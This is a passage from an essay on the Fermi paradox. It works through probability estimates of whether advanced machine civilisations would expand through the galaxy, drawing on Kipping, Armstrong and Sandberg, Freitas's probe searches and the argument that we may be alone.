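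These calculations assume that the civilisations decide independently, but something they have in common might lead them all to the same choice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a common cause keeps every machine at home, and that otherwise each machine has a 2% chance of expanding. Each machine's overall chance of expanding is still 1%, but the probability that all 1,000 stay home is now about one half. Even a 1% chance of a common cause raises the probability that they all stay home to about 1 in 100, from 4 in 100,000 if they decide independently.

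So the explanation needs a cause that could affect civilisations that have never met. For example, every careful machine might work out that distant copies become rivals. Travel between stars might also be much harder than Tipler thought, but then the silence would not be evidence of what machines want. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that any shared motive could be strong enough, since it would have to hold for every civilisation and every group within each one.

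Their objection about groups is weaker for machines than for people. A million copies of one program, given the same information, may all make the same choice, so they should count as one civilisation in the table rather than a million. This reasoning doesn't apply to programs that arose separately around different stars. However, if instrumental convergence is strong enough to make nearly every machine expand, the silence is better evidence that very few such machines exist.

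Kipping extends the problem to the whole universe. He calculates that if expansion could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and moved at a tenth of the speed of light, one launch per million galaxies would be enough to fill half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies would be enough.

These figures apply only to a drastic kind of expansion, which Kipping defines as one that leaves no room for observers like us. Anyone who can ask Fermi's question must therefore live in a region that the expansion hasn't reached. Our existence would be poor evidence against such expansion, just as a survivor's existence is poor evidence that a disease is mild. Kipping acknowledges that researchers have no agreed theory of how to correct for this selection effect.

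Telescopes provide evidence that doesn't depend only on our existence. Ivliev describes a survey that looked for galaxies glowing with the waste heat of civilisations that use most of their starlight, and found no obvious cases. That is evidence against machines using up matter on the scale of galaxies, but hardly any against a machine that sends a few probes to look. Robert Freitas searched for such probes in the early 1980s at places near the Earth and Moon where an object can stay using little fuel, and found none. But a small dead probe could be lying unnoticed on an asteroid. If every civilisation had sent one such probe to each star and then lost interest, the sky would look much as it does now.

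### Whether anyone else is there

All these explanations assume that other civilisations exist. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord questioned that assumption in *Dissolving the Fermi paradox*. As Ivliev summarises it, they found that we are so uncertain about the biology that we may plausibly be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe.

An average can obscure the possibility that no other machine civilisations exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that life starts easily and the galaxy has produced 1,000 others, and a 50% chance that life starts so rarely that it has produced none. The average is 500, which makes the silence seem astonishing, even though there is a 50% chance that there are no others.

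This also affects what we can infer about motives. Suppose we think, before looking at the sky, that there is a 10% chance that something keeps all advanced machines at home, and that otherwise each has a 1% chance of expanding. If we knew there had been 1,000 civilisations, seeing a galaxy that looks empty would raise that 10% to more than 99.9%, because without a common reason to stay home, at least one machine would almost certainly have expanded.

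If we start with an even chance that nobody else exists, the silence raises the probability that advanced machines would stay at home to only about 18%. It raises the probability that we are alone from 50% to about 91%, because an empty galaxy is silent whatever machines are like. The more likely we already thought it was that we are alone, the less we can learn about machines' motives from the silence. Walton himself favours the view that we are the first in the galaxy to reach this stage, which would mean that no advanced machine here has yet had the chance to explore or stay at home.
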